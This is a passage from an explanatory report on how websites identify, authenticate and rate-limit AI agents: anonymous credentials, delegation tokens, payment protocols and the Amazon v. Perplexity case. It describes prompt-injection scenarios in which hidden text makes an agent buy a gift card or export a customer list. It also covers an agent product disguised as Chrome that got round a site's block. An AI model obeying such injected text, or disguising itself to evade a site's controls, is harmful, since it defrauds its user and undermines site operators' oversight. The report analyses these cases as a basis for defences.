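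The card contains only what the operator chooses to claim. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that malicious operators may list properties that are not theirs, and they require sites to check any signatures present. A valid signature shows which key signed the card, but an impostor can use its own key to sign a card bearing a famous company's name. A false claim can still give a site clear grounds to block an agent, for example if the operator promises ten requests a second and the agent sends a thousand.

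The May 2026 version leaves the privacy section and the format for controlling request rates unfinished. It also sets no rules for whom a registry should admit or how an operator can appeal, so each registry's owner decides. Cloudflare intends to host one of the first registries. If most sites subscribe to that one, the shared format will do little to reduce the company's influence.

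## Anonymous credentials for bots

Web Bot Auth and Cloudflare's directory both give an agent a name that sites can recognise and therefore block, which is a drawback for bots like the Consumer Reports price checker. An anonymous credential proves that its holder belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is. With one, a shop could confirm that a visiting agent has passed somebody's checks and is within its request limit, but could not identify the agent.

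Rescorla and Barnes proposed such a system, Anonymous Bot Authentication, in April 2026 and revised it in July. They have in mind bots that compare prices, track law enforcement activity on government sites, or look for discrimination in job and housing adverts. They describe the design as work in progress that has not yet had significant security analysis.

### Privacy Pass

The basic technique was originally designed for people. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) traces it to Privacy Pass, a 2018 protocol meant to spare Tor users from constant Cloudflare CAPTCHAs. A visitor who solves one puzzle receives several tokens and later hands one over instead of solving another. Even if the CAPTCHA company and the sites compare records, they cannot tell which visitor received which token.

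This works because the issuer signs each token without seeing it. In simplified form, the visitor's browser picks two random numbers, *k* and *r*. The issuer has a public key *e* and a private key *d*, related so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original number. (All the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a large public number.)

```
Browser sends:     k × r^e
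Issuer returns:    (k × r^e)^d  =  k^d × r
Browser computes:  (k^d × r) / r  =  k^d
```

The result, *k^d*, is a valid signature on *k*, but the issuer saw only *k* mixed with *r*. A site that later receives the token checks the signature and makes sure nobody has used *k* there before.

Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) considers anonymous tokens for AI agents. If an agent company gave each user 100 tokens an hour, a site could limit one heavy user without limiting the others. But a user cannot safely show the same token to two sites, because the sites could compare records and link the visits, and nobody can cancel tokens already issued.

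### From registration to the first page

Rescorla and Barnes take their terms and most of their cryptography from *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026). An anchor is an organisation that checks agents and vouches for them. It might require an agent's operator to be a registered company, own a domain name or pay $100. An agent that meets the anchor's requirements receives an endorsement, a small signed file that it can use at any number of sites.

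A moderator sets and enforces a site's limits, and a shop can be its own moderator. On its first visit, the agent has to prove to the moderator that it holds an endorsement. Showing the endorsement file would make the agent recognisable, so it sends a zero-knowledge proof instead. This is a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement is that the agent holds a file signed by this anchor.

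The proof alone would let an agent redeem one endorsement all day and collect a new allowance each time. The agent therefore also has to send a value called a nullifier, which it computes from a secret tied to the endorsement, the moderator's domain name and the current time window:

```
nullifier = F(secret, "shop.example", 1 December)
```

The function *F* always gives the same output for the same inputs, but the output looks random to anyone without the secret. The proof also shows that the agent calculated the nullifier correctly. An agent that redeems its endorsement twice at one shop on the same day has to send the same nullifier both times, so the shop refuses the second attempt. At another shop, or on another day, the nullifier is different and nobody can link it to the first. The anchor must not know the secret, or it could compute the nullifiers and recognise its own clients. Rescorla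 and Barnes point out that MoLE's version of this calculation seems to leave out the moderator's identity, which might prevent an agent from using one endorsement at several sites.

If the proof is valid and the nullifier is new, the moderator issues a credential with a usage limit. Every agent from the same anchor gets the same limit, because an unusual limit would make its holder recognisable. The credential holds a hidden balance. With each request, the agent proves that it has enough left, spends the credential and receives a replacement with a lower balance. Cloudflare explains that the agent can do this without disclosing the balance by proving that the remaining balance is a sum of binary digits multiplied by 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on (12 is 8 + 4, for example), because such a sum cannot be negative.

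The agent uses the computationally demanding general-purpose proof only once per site and time window, then a credential that takes less computation for each request. Cloudflare measured about 1.8 milliseconds of server time per use of the credential, about 48 times as long as checking a common type of Privacy Pass token. That hardly matters for a kettle order, but Schlesinger and colleagues warn that attackers could flood a moderator with invalid proofs to make it spend time checking them.

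### Two agents with 100 requests each

Suppose ExampleAgent, which buys kettles, and PriceCheck, a consumer group's bot, have registered with the same anchor. The shop allows each agent from that anchor 100 requests a day. On 1 December, PriceCheck looks at 40 pages. ExampleAgent uses all 100 requests and then tries to get more.

| Event | What reaches the shop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PriceCheck redeems its endorsement | A valid proof and the nullifier 7f3a | A credential worth 100 requests |
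| ExampleAgent redeems its endorsement | A valid proof and the nullifier c218 | A credential worth 100 requests |
| The agents make 140 requests between them | 140 valid credentials, no two alike | 140 pages |
| ExampleAgent tries a 101st request | No valid proof, since the balance would be −1 | Refusal |
| ExampleAgent presents an old copy of its credential, saved when it had 60 requests left | A one-time number that the shop has already recorded | Refusal |
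| ExampleAgent redeems its endorsement again | The nullifier c218 for a second time | Refusal |

The shop can work out from the 140 requests that each agent made at least 40, because neither could make more than 100. It cannot tell which agent opened a given page, or whether two pages went to the same agent. The repeated nullifier shows that somebody tried to cheat but does not identify them. The shop cannot usefully warn a rival shop about c218, because the same agent has a different nullifier there. On 2 December, ExampleAgent can redeem its endorsement under a new nullifier and make up to 100 more requests.

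With only two agents registered, the shop could guess right half the time, so an agent needs many others under the same anchor to hide among. The cryptography also doesn't hide the traces that sites already collect. If PriceCheck always visits from the same IP address, the shop can recognise it without any credential.

### What a site can still control

The design's main strength is limiting floods of requests, but Rescorla and Barnes list other uses. A site could admit only agents whose anchor certifies that they belong to non-profits or take part in a payment scheme. If the anchors vouch only for bots, the site could also serve bots different content than it serves people, or count them separately.

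A site cannot use the credential to block or admit one named bot, or to audit a particular bot's behaviour over time. It also cannot recognise its own contractors, such as a service that checks whether the site is online. Rescorla and Barnes chose these limits because a site that can audit one bot can also discriminate against it. The limits weaken if anchors become too specialised. An anchor with a single client effectively identifies that client, so a site that accepts only that anchor is allowing only that client.

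A site can still cut off an agent that it catches misbehaving. IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026), which covers the type of credential that Rescorla and Barnes use, describes how a site can end a session by refusing to issue the replacement credential. But the site has to decide before it responds to the agent's request. If the shop's staff find an attack in the logs that evening, the agent will already have exchanged the credential it used, so it is too late to withhold the replacement.

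Many attacks are also visible only as a pattern across several requests, which the shop can't link to each other. Cloudflare suggests deducting more credits for suspicious requests. If a failed login used 20 credits and an ordinary page used one, an agent with 100 credits could fail five times before running out. The balance would then roughly reflect the agent's past conduct, and the shop could use it without seeing the number.

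### Borrowed and purchased allowances

Two operators can get around the limit by sharing endorsements. If one agent visits only shops and another visits only news sites, each can also use the other's endorsement on the sites the other never visits, so both get 200 requests a day where they need them. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge this weakness, and it is hard to see how a moderator could detect the sharing.

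Cheap registration is a bigger problem. Schlesinger and colleagues calculate that a malicious user who holds *E* endorsements and can make *X* requests before losing a credential gets *X × E* requests in total. An attacker limited to 100 requests per credential would need 500 endorsements to copy a 50,000-page catalogue in a day. At $100 each, the endorsements would cost $50,000, which is too much to spend on copying most catalogues, though they would also work at every other shop that accepts the anchor. If the anchor requires only an email address, they cost next to nothing.

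This is the Sybil attack again, and anonymity makes it harder to spot. A shop might become suspicious if it saw 500 unfamiliar names on the same morning, but with anonymous credentials it sees only 500 new nullifiers, as it would on any busy morning. Only the anchor can notice that 500 similar applicants registered in one week, and an anchor that earns money from registrations may not check carefully.

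### PACT

Similar technology is meant to help people too. In December 2025, Trouton (2025) of Google asked an anti-fraud group at the web standards body W3C to discuss Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). Engineers met at Cloudflare's London office in May 2026 and sketched the architecture that became MoLE. Schlesinger (2026) reports that they counted AI agents in browsers as user agents (software that acts for a person on the web), so the plan covers these agents too. Cloudflare announced PACT on 22 June with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and the e-commerce company Shopify.

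PACT's anchors would be sites and services where people already have something hard to obtain in bulk, such as a paid subscription, a phone number or an account in good standing. A VPN company, for example, could vouch for its subscribers. Sites that now block the VPN because of a few abusers could then limit each subscriber separately.

PACT also hides which anchor vouched for the visitor, so the moderator learns only that the anchor is one it trusts. This answers a dilemma that Thomson describes for an earlier browser scheme, Private State Tokens. If only a few organisations can issue tokens, they gain a lot of power, but if anyone can, the particular set of tokens in a person's browser becomes a fingerprint.

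Hiding which anchor a visitor used makes it harder to set a fair limit. Suppose a moderator trusts both a bank and a free discussion forum, and an attacker has one bank account and 1,000 forum accounts. A starting balance of 100 would give the attacker about 100,000 requests, so the moderator might start everyone at five, including the bank's customers. Mozilla accepts that the starting balance has to suit the weakest anchor, and relies on moderators to raise it for visitors who behave well. Notes from a W3C (2023) discussion describe the underlying issue with hardware, where a limit tied to a $1,000 device is more expensive to get round than one tied to a $1 device.

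An agent can carry its user's credential. The user then loses access if the agent misbehaves, and so has a good reason to supervise it. But Schlesinger and colleagues write that a moderator cannot tell from the credential whether a person or an agent is presenting it. The credential shows that somebody once satisfied an anchor and that the balance has not run out, so a script running unattended passes the same check. Cloudflare therefore overstates what the tokens do when it says in its announcement that they can "prove that a human is in the loop".

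PACT was not yet live at the end of July 2026, according to *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026). That month's drafts still lacked important parts of the design. *MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) does not specify how keys change or how a browser can check that a moderator has not padded its list with fake anchors, which would leave visitors with fewer real people to hide among. A method for identifying a hidden anchor that keeps vouching for abusers has also yet to be written. Without such a method, a moderator has little reason to try an unfamiliar anchor.

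### Web Environment Integrity

Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* presents PACT as an alternative to device attestation, in which a device's hardware or operating system certifies to a site what software is running. Google proposed one such system, Web Environment Integrity, and abandoned it in 2023. It would have given sites information about a visitor's browser, operating system and device that the visitor could not fake. This could have helped sites detect scripts that pose as Chrome, like those in the earlier examples.

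Critics feared that it would exclude people merely for using unusual software. Mozilla argued that users would have lost control to the attester, which would decide which devices and systems to certify, and to the site, which would decide which certified browsers to admit. If popular sites had drawn up lists of approved browsers, a new browser could hardly have found users, since it would not have worked on those sites. Mozilla has an interest in the matter because its browser competes with Google's, but the objection is sound for anyone who writes their own software. Sites could have blocked a student's well-behaved, home-made agent on Linux while still admitting a spammer with a certified phone.

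Apple has used a milder form of attestation, called Private Access Tokens, since 2022. These are Privacy Pass tokens for people with Apple devices, and sites cannot use them to link a person's visits. Mozilla says the tokens show that rate limits work, but objects that they tie access to expensive hardware that the manufacturer controls.

PACT lets each moderator choose its anchors, so no single manufacturer decides who gets in. In practice, though, moderators that can't easily judge new anchors will probably stick to a few well-known ones, and Mozilla itself warns that this could create new gatekeepers. Schlesinger and colleagues also concede that a moderator benefits from covering many sites, which favours companies of Cloudflare's size. Search Engine Journal's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* criticises Cloudflare's announcement for omitting who will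 issue the tokens. People with no suitable anchor would still face CAPTCHAs and login pages.

### Tracing one harmful agent

Suppose an anchor has 5,000 clients and one of them steals a shop's customer records with a single request. The shop logged the request but cannot connect it to a nullifier. The anchor has a list of 5,000 operators but cannot tell which of them visited the shop. Pooling their records would not help, because the cryptography protects clients even when the two cooperate. Chan and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary that releases a name only for legal action, but this scheme has no equivalent. The shop can look for other clues, such as the IP address, or it can stop accepting the anchor, which would also shut out the other 4,999 clients, which did nothing wrong.

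A rate limit does little to prevent this kind of harm. For example, all 13 attacks on the Library and Archives Canada site would have fit easily within a limit of 100 requests.

Supporters of anonymity can fairly reply that a signature would not have caught the thief either, since someone who plans to steal records will not sign under a traceable name. The real drawback of anonymity is that nobody can trace agents whose operators would have identified them honestly, such as a reputable company's agent that goes wrong during a test.

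Mozilla notes that an operator can act as the anchor for its own agents, which is a reasonable compromise for large companies. In Rescorla and Barnes's basic design, the site can see which anchor vouched for an agent, so a site owner would know that the agent came from OpenAI, say, but not which customer had sent it. The owner could report a harmful request to OpenAI, which could look for it in its records of its agents' actions. Cloudflare favours a similar division, with signatures to identify the company and anonymous credentials to limit its individual users.

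Sites can also vary their requirements according to what an agent is doing. Reading public pages does limited harm, mostly through the volume of requests, which a rate limit can control. The site can require a login before an agent posts a review or places an order, and a shop needs a delivery address to ship goods anyway.

The compromise works less well for the consumer group. If the group acts as the anchor for its only bot, the shop can recognise the bot as easily as if the bot had signed its name. To stay anonymous, the group has to share an anchor with many strangers, and if one of them attacks a shop, the group may lose its access too.

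## Credentials that show whom an agent acts for

With anonymous credentials, a shop can limit each visitor without identifying them. For logins and orders, it may want to know more about the user, but the signature on an agent's request identifies at most the operator. Suppose one of ExampleAgent's 50,000 users has it copy the shop's whole catalogue every night. Those requests carry the same valid signature as everyone else's, so the shop must either tolerate the copying or block ExampleAgent and lose its other 49,999 users. The problem is growing as companies launch personal agents that run in the cloud. Rijo reports that Cloudflare names Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots as examples.

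A delegation credential could fill this gap. It is a signed statement that a user has given an agent certain powers.

### How a delegation credential works

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the credential on two existing login standards, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. OAuth 2.0 lets one service use a person's account at another without the password. For example, a person can approve a calendar app once, and the app receives a token, a piece of data that lets it read their flights from an airline's website. OpenID Connect adds an ID token, in which a login provider states who the user is. Buttons such as "Sign in with Google" use OpenID Connect.

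The proposal combines three tokens:

- The user's ID token is the same as in an ordinary login.
- The agent's ID token contains an identifier for the agent and can also describe what it is able to do.
- The delegation token sets out what the agent may do and until when. The user signs it, and it contains short codes computed from the other two tokens, so another agent can't attach the permission to itself.

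The user first registers the agent with the login provider, though the agent's operator could do this for them in the background. Signing is harder because few people manage their own private keys, so a phone, the login provider or the operator would probably hold the key for them. If the operator holds it, the signature is little better evidence that the user agreed than the operator's word.

Since January 2020, an OAuth extension called token exchange has allowed one token to identify both a user and the software acting for them. But according to Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), most agent software still uses the user's own token, so the logs show only the user. The payments company Block has built an internal system that distinguishes the user from the agent.

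If ExampleAgent starts a helper agent and passes it the checkout, the shop has to decide whether the user's permission covers the helper too. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a series of meetings at which the OAuth working group re-examined its old assumptions, partly because of agents. The proposals discussed vary in maturity, and discussion in the group does not make any of them a standard.

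### Buying a kettle with a £40 limit

A delegation token for the kettle might look like this, in an invented format:

```
{
  "user_id_token":  "code:81c4...",
  "agent_id_token": "code:e07b...",
  "allow":          "buy from shop.example",
  "max_total":      "40.00 GBP",
  "max_orders":     1,
  "expires":        "2026-12-01T18:00Z",
  "revocation":     "https://login.example/revoked",
  "signature":      "..."
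}
```

At the checkout, the agent presents all three tokens. The shop verifies the two ID tokens with the login provider, recomputes the codes and checks the user's signature. It then queries the revocation address to see whether the user has cancelled the permission, and compares the order with the limits.

| What the agent tries | Result |
|---|---|
| A £55 kettle | Refusal, because the price is over £40 |
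| A £36 kettle with £6 delivery | Refusal, because the total is £42 |
| A £34 kettle with £4 delivery | The shop accepts the order |
| A £2 packet of descaler, as a second order | Refusal, because the token allows one order |
| The £38 order at 18:10 instead | Refusal, because the token expired at 18:00 |

None of these refusals depends on the AI model following its instructions. South and colleagues want ordinary software to enforce the limits, because a model may misread a plain-language instruction or be tricked. Users could still write their wishes in plain language. A model would turn them into precise rules, which the user would approve before they took effect.

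The shop has a reason to ignore the limit, since doing so would earn it a £55 sale. The token at least gives the user evidence in the dispute that follows. Flanagan thinks perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents is to work out who is liable, for instance when an agent exceeds its user's budget.

The limit also works only because the token names a single shop. If it allowed one order of up to £40 at any shop, ten shops could each accept a £38 order without seeing the others, and the user would have spent £380. A budget across several shops therefore needs somebody who sees every payment. Cloudflare announced a wallet that could fill this role in August 2026. According to ID Tech Wire's *Cloudflare introduces wallet handles for AI agent identity and payments* (2026), an owner will be able to give each agent an allowance, a list of permitted merchants and a maximum transaction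 size. At the time, people could only reserve account names, with payments to follow.

### Visa's and Mastercard's protocols

Card companies already see the payments and know the cardholder. In October 2025, Cloudflare announced Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which Cloudflare had helped develop (Cloudflare, 2025). Mastercard has a similar system called Agent Pay. Both build on Web Bot Auth signatures. An agent's developer registers it with the card company, which lists the agent's public key in its own directory. *Securing agentic commerce*, Lohe and Allen's account of the two systems for Cloudflare, does not explain what Visa or Mastercard check before they admit an agent, although a shop's trust depends heavily on those checks.

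In Lohe and Allen's sample request, the signature covers the shop's host name and the page's path, and it is valid for an hour. It also covers a nonce, which both protocols require to protect against replays. A tag shows whether the agent is browsing (`agent-browser-auth`) or paying (`agent-payer-auth`). The sample has the general `web-bot-auth` tag instead, probably by mistake, and would fail the check that the same post describes. Cloudflare can run the checks for the shop.

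The merchant learns that the agent is registered and whether it is there to browse or buy, and can link it to a consumer's identity. The merchant can also tell the agent how to pay. Lohe and Allen mention that merchants may need to know the shopper's instructions, but none of the functions they list passes on a spending limit. The sample request doesn't name a cardholder either, so the link to the consumer has to come from another part of the exchange.

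Cloudflare also planned a setting that would let every registered agent bypass a shop's other bot defences, so those defences would miss one that misbehaved.

Adoption is hard to measure. Cloudflare's announcement mentions agents shopping at "millions of merchants", but this is probably the number of merchants the card networks reach, not the number that check these signatures. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Visa and Mastercard were still adapting their payment systems for agents. That same month, Loosemore (2026) wrote in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, that agents were beginning to pay on their own, but only "at the margins".

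### Blocking one account instead of the whole service

Cloudflare offers sites a way to single out one user that does not depend on the agent carrying a credential. When someone logs in, its software turns the username into a code called a Hashed User ID:

```
alice at shop.example  →  5d1e...
alice at news.example  →  b90c...
```

The code stays the same from visit to visit but differs between sites, so the shop and the newspaper can't use it to match their customers. Lee writes in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* that Cloudflare does not log or store the username itself as part of the service.

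Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026), published on 4 November, connects this system to personal agents. According to AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026), a shop can now block one account's code without blocking the agent's other users. The shop's login records also identify any personal agent that Cloudflare recognises. If an unfamiliar agent logs in to an old account, someone may have stolen the password.

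The shop could always close an account itself, but the code lets it combine the account with Cloudflare's data on the traffic and stop requests before they reach its servers. The code doesn't help against a user who copies the catalogue without logging in. An abuser can also open a new account, though Lee argues that creating credible accounts takes more effort than changing IP addresses, and Cloudflare flags throwaway email addresses at sign-up.

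Stolen accounts are a bigger problem. Lee writes that 41% of logins across Cloudflare's network used leaked credentials, so many people who log in with a valid username may not own the account. Blocking a stolen account stops the thief but also locks out the owner. Lee also describes an account active in New York, London and San Francisco within five minutes. This looks like theft, but a Londoner with agents in two American data centres could produce the same pattern.

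Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection (Early Access)* describes the Hashed User ID as an opt-in feature for customers on its enterprise bot-management plan, so small sites may not be able to use it.

### The Trusted Agent Delegation coalition

On 5 November, the day after announcing the new controls, Cloudflare set out a broader plan in *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)*. Its central rule is the Intermediation Principle. As Rijo reports it, a user and a site should keep the same business relationship, and everyone the same security duties, when an agent acts between them. A shop should therefore be able to recognise a user who sends an agent and hold them accountable, as it could if they had visited the site themselves. The agent and its operator should be accountable too.

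The plan includes a four-level scale of user identity. A scale makes sense because sites need different amounts of information for different tasks. For example, a pseudonym is enough to recognise a returning customer. If agents and sites agreed on the levels, a site could ask for the lowest one that suited the task. But sites might instead ask for the highest level every time, as many already do with sign-up forms.

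Cloudflare wants open standards that let an agent prove whom it works for, and announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to take the work to standards bodies. Cloudflare did not name the members, so outsiders can't tell whether the large agent companies support the coalition or whether anyone in it represents users. AiSeek describes passing on a user's context as a future goal that still requires ways to protect privacy, judge reputation and establish accountability.

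### What the user gives away

The available schemes differ in how much they reveal.

| Scheme | What the shop learns about the user | Who else may learn something |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's signature alone | Nothing | Nobody new |
| Delegation token | An identity from the login provider, and the limits the user set | The login provider, about which shops the agent visits |
| Trusted Agent Protocol and Agent Pay | A link to a consumer's identity | The card company, which sees the payment anyway |
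| Hashed User ID | Almost nothing new, since the shop has the username | Cloudflare, which processes the username |

The limits in a delegation token can be sensitive. A shop that knows the agent may spend up to £40 has little reason to offer it a kettle for £30. A wallet that declines any payment above £40 protects the user just as well without showing the shop the limit in advance.

Other errands reveal far more than a budget. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline that sees only the agent's searches would learn much less than one that receives the full instruction. South and colleagues suggest that the delegation token could include a summary of the agent's goal, to help sites direct it to the right pages. Including that summary seems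 unwise for an errand like this.

Flanagan also worries that the information agents exchange to gain trust could let different services link one person's activities. But a site can often check that an agent has authority without learning who granted it. South and colleagues describe verifiable credentials, an alternative to OpenID Connect. These can disclose selected facts, such as that the holder may place an order, and don't always need a central login provider. South and colleagues still favour combining the two, because companies already have well-tested software for OpenID Connect, including ways to cancel tokens.

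### A hijacked agent with valid credentials

Suppose a review on the kettle page contains hidden text instructing AI agents to buy a £38 gift card instead and paste its code into a web form. ExampleAgent obeys. The order is the first one, goes to the right shop, costs less than £40 and is placed before 18:00. Every token is genuine, so the shop accepts the order and the thief gets the gift card.

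The token limited the loss, which might otherwise have been £500. A "kettles only" rule would have prevented the theft, but it would also have ruled out a kettle and toaster on offer together for £35. South and colleagues acknowledge that precise rules suit lists of resources, such as files or web addresses, better than open-ended tasks. An agent that runs someone's email or company accounts needs such broad powers that a hijacker could do serious damage without exceeding them.

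A delegation token can also be out of date without any attack. If a user authorizes an agent to buy a kettle, then buys one themselves and forgets to cancel the permission, the agent's order still goes through. The token shows what the user allowed when they signed it, and the shop would have to ask them to find out whether they still want the kettle.

Naming the agent separately from the user still helps to establish afterwards who did what. Darinor describes an agent tricked by hidden instructions into exporting a customer list at 2 a.m. If the agent uses an employee's own token, the records show a legitimate export by that employee. If the token named both, the records would show that an agent did it. The export would still succeed, though, if the employee had authorized the agent to make one.

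Loosemore therefore recommends that a service set its own limits as well as checking the operator's signature and the user's permission. For example, it could cap spending and ask the user "are you sure?" before anything unusual or irreversible. The question has to reach the user by a route the agent doesn't control, such as a phone notification, or a hijacked agent could answer it. Services also have to ask sparingly, because people who see too many requests start approving them without reading. Users might tolerate confirming each £38 order, but not each page the agent opens.

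An attacker who knows or guesses the limits of a hijacked agent's permission can stay inside them, as the gift card thief did. Loosemore is therefore too optimistic in writing that a well-behaved agent stays within its permission and a hijacked one won't. Delegations also don't prevent Sybil attacks, since a ticket tout with 500 accounts can sign 500 valid delegations.

Many agents will carry no delegation credential at all, including some that work in the user's own logged-in browser. Loosemore's first check rejects software that identifies itself as an agent but has no signature, so a student's home-made agent would have a better chance of getting in by posing as the student. The service's own caps and confirmations apply however an agent presents itself.

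## Amazon v. Perplexity and the legal duty to identify an agent

An agent that poses as its user can skip any check a site sets for agents. In a lawsuit against Perplexity, Amazon is trying to establish that an AI company breaks the law if its agent keeps accessing a site disguised as its user after the site has refused it.

The dispute concerns the Assistant, an AI agent in Perplexity's web browser, Comet. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step, according to the appeals court's description quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The browser runs on the user's computer and uses the user's Amazon account. An agent that shares a person's passwords and cookies, the small files that keep them logged in, is "basically the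 user", in the words of the technology blog Educated Guesswork. The passwords and cookies don't have to reach the company behind the AI model, because the browser sends them directly to the site.

### What Amazon says Comet concealed

In a letter to Perplexity on 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) says it noticed Comet's agent in its store in early August, and accuses Perplexity of trying to hide the agent by identifying Comet as Google Chrome. Amazon's conditions of use require AI agents to act transparently, and Perplexity refused to comply. Amazon then blocked Comet, and says Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours to get round the block. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) adds that Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity also declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise the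 agent and block it.

Comet is built on Chromium, so it has a technical reason to send a user-agent string like Chrome's. But a browser can add its own name to the end of that string, and pages should still display properly. Compatibility therefore doesn't explain why Perplexity left Comet's name out.

In a statement that Sneos (2025) reposted, Perplexity defended the omission by arguing that a user's AI assistant must be "indistinguishable from you" because it visits a site with your credentials, permissions and rights. It also argued that companies may not discriminate against users over which AI they choose. AI Central's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity Over AI Shopping Assistant* reports that Perplexity distinguishes such assistants from crawlers and scrapers because the assistants act only when a particular user asks. Perplexity published its reply on 4 November and accused Amazon of "litigious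 bullying", according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). Amazon sued the same day.

### How the courts have ruled

Amazon relies on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law from the 1980s that prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, and on a similar California law. It had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). In that case the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform can revoke another company's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords with that company (Jones Day, 2026). If the company keeps accessing the platform after a cease-and-desist letter, that counts as unauthorised access. No court had applied this rule to AI agents before.

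In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding that Comet enters accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Chesney ordered Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and destroy its copies of Amazon's data. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

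Perplexity told the appeals court that the Assistant acts no differently from a person who visits Amazon in a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). Several civil-liberties groups supported Perplexity, including the Knight First Amendment Institute, which urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the computer-access laws. Mozilla and EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). Their interest extends beyond shopping because a broad reading might also apply to journalists and researchers who collect data from sites that forbid it. Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of the law. One judge at the 11 June hearing worried about the unintended consequences of applying a decades-old computer fraud law to AI, according to Law360's *Amazon.com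 Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. The court reasoned that the CFAA applies to the person or company that accesses a computer, and that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help and that Perplexity does not access Amazon at all, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the CFAA. The California law also covers causing access, but the judges thought Amazon's claim under it would probably fail for the same reason.

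The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused. The CFAA carries criminal penalties, and the judges feared that Amazon's interpretation could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals. They added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

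Perplexity benefited from an argument that it had undercut in its own publicity. Its November statement contrasted older software, "a tool, like a wrench", with agents that are becoming "labor: an assistant, an employee". If the court had taken the second description seriously, it might have asked whose employee the Assistant was.

The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as a tort (a civil wrong). Their reasoning also depends on how Comet works. ExampleAgent's browser runs on the operator's machines, so a court could more easily find that the operator, rather than the user, accessed the shop.

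Even when an agent runs on a user's own computer, the line between supplying a tool and helping to operate it is unclear. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, comments alongside McCarthy that courts may now have to examine what an AI company does to help its users. He cites a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster defeated RMG, a company that supplied software ticket brokers used to buy tickets in bulk. The facts are murky, but as Goldman reads them, the brokers ran the software and RMG helped by passing their requests through many IP addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Perplexity also seems to do more than supply a tool, because its servers send the Assistant instructions for navigating each page.

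Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The lawsuit continues in the district court, where Amazon can still try to prove its claims.

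### May a site refuse an agent that its customer has authorised?

Amazon may still block Comet whenever it can recognise the browser, because the Ninth Circuit did not order Amazon to let the Assistant in. In a footnote, the judges confirmed that Amazon can regulate access through its terms of service with customers, so it could probably close the account of someone who shops through Comet. That would be a clumsy remedy, because the customer doesn't decide what user-agent string the browser sends and Amazon would lose a buyer.

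For now, Perplexity has little legal reason to identify the Assistant. Not identifying it helps Perplexity avoid a block, and the CFAA probably doesn't apply, at least in the western states and for agents that work like the Assistant.

The consumer-choice argument is that shoppers have always decided which software to use. Someone with a disability may rely on an agent to check out at all, and a shop free to refuse any software it dislikes could refuse that agent. Amazon's position as a competitor strengthens the argument. It has its own AI shopping tools and sells advertising in its search results, which an outside agent might ignore. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle AI rivals, Law360 reports. Amazon's stated objection was partly about quality. A spokesperson told AFP, in a story carried by LexisNexis, that Comet provided a "significantly degraded" shopping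 and customer service experience. Customers can judge that for themselves, though Amazon may have to deal with their complaints.

Security is a better reason for Amazon to want to know which visitors are agents. If hidden text like that in the gift card example worked on every copy of the Assistant, Amazon would want to pause purchases through Comet until Perplexity fixed the flaw. It could not do so if the Assistant's visits looked like those of thousands of people using Chrome.

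These arguments conflict less than the two companies suggest. Amazon needs agents to be labelled so it can respond to a security flaw in one, but a flaw would not justify excluding every outside agent permanently. Perplexity has good reason to fear discrimination, but privacy is a weak reason to omit the label, since the name "Comet" reveals nothing about who the user is. A law could require agents to identify themselves and very large shops to give a good reason for refusing an agent. If the law required only identification, Amazon would decide which assistants its customers can use.

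Even under that compromise, people would dispute what counts as a good reason. Goldman points out that site owners need legal power to fend off hostile attacks, but will claim more than they need. If the law relied on each site's terms instead, ordinary people could face legal trouble for visiting a site without first reading its rules.

### Laws that require disclosure

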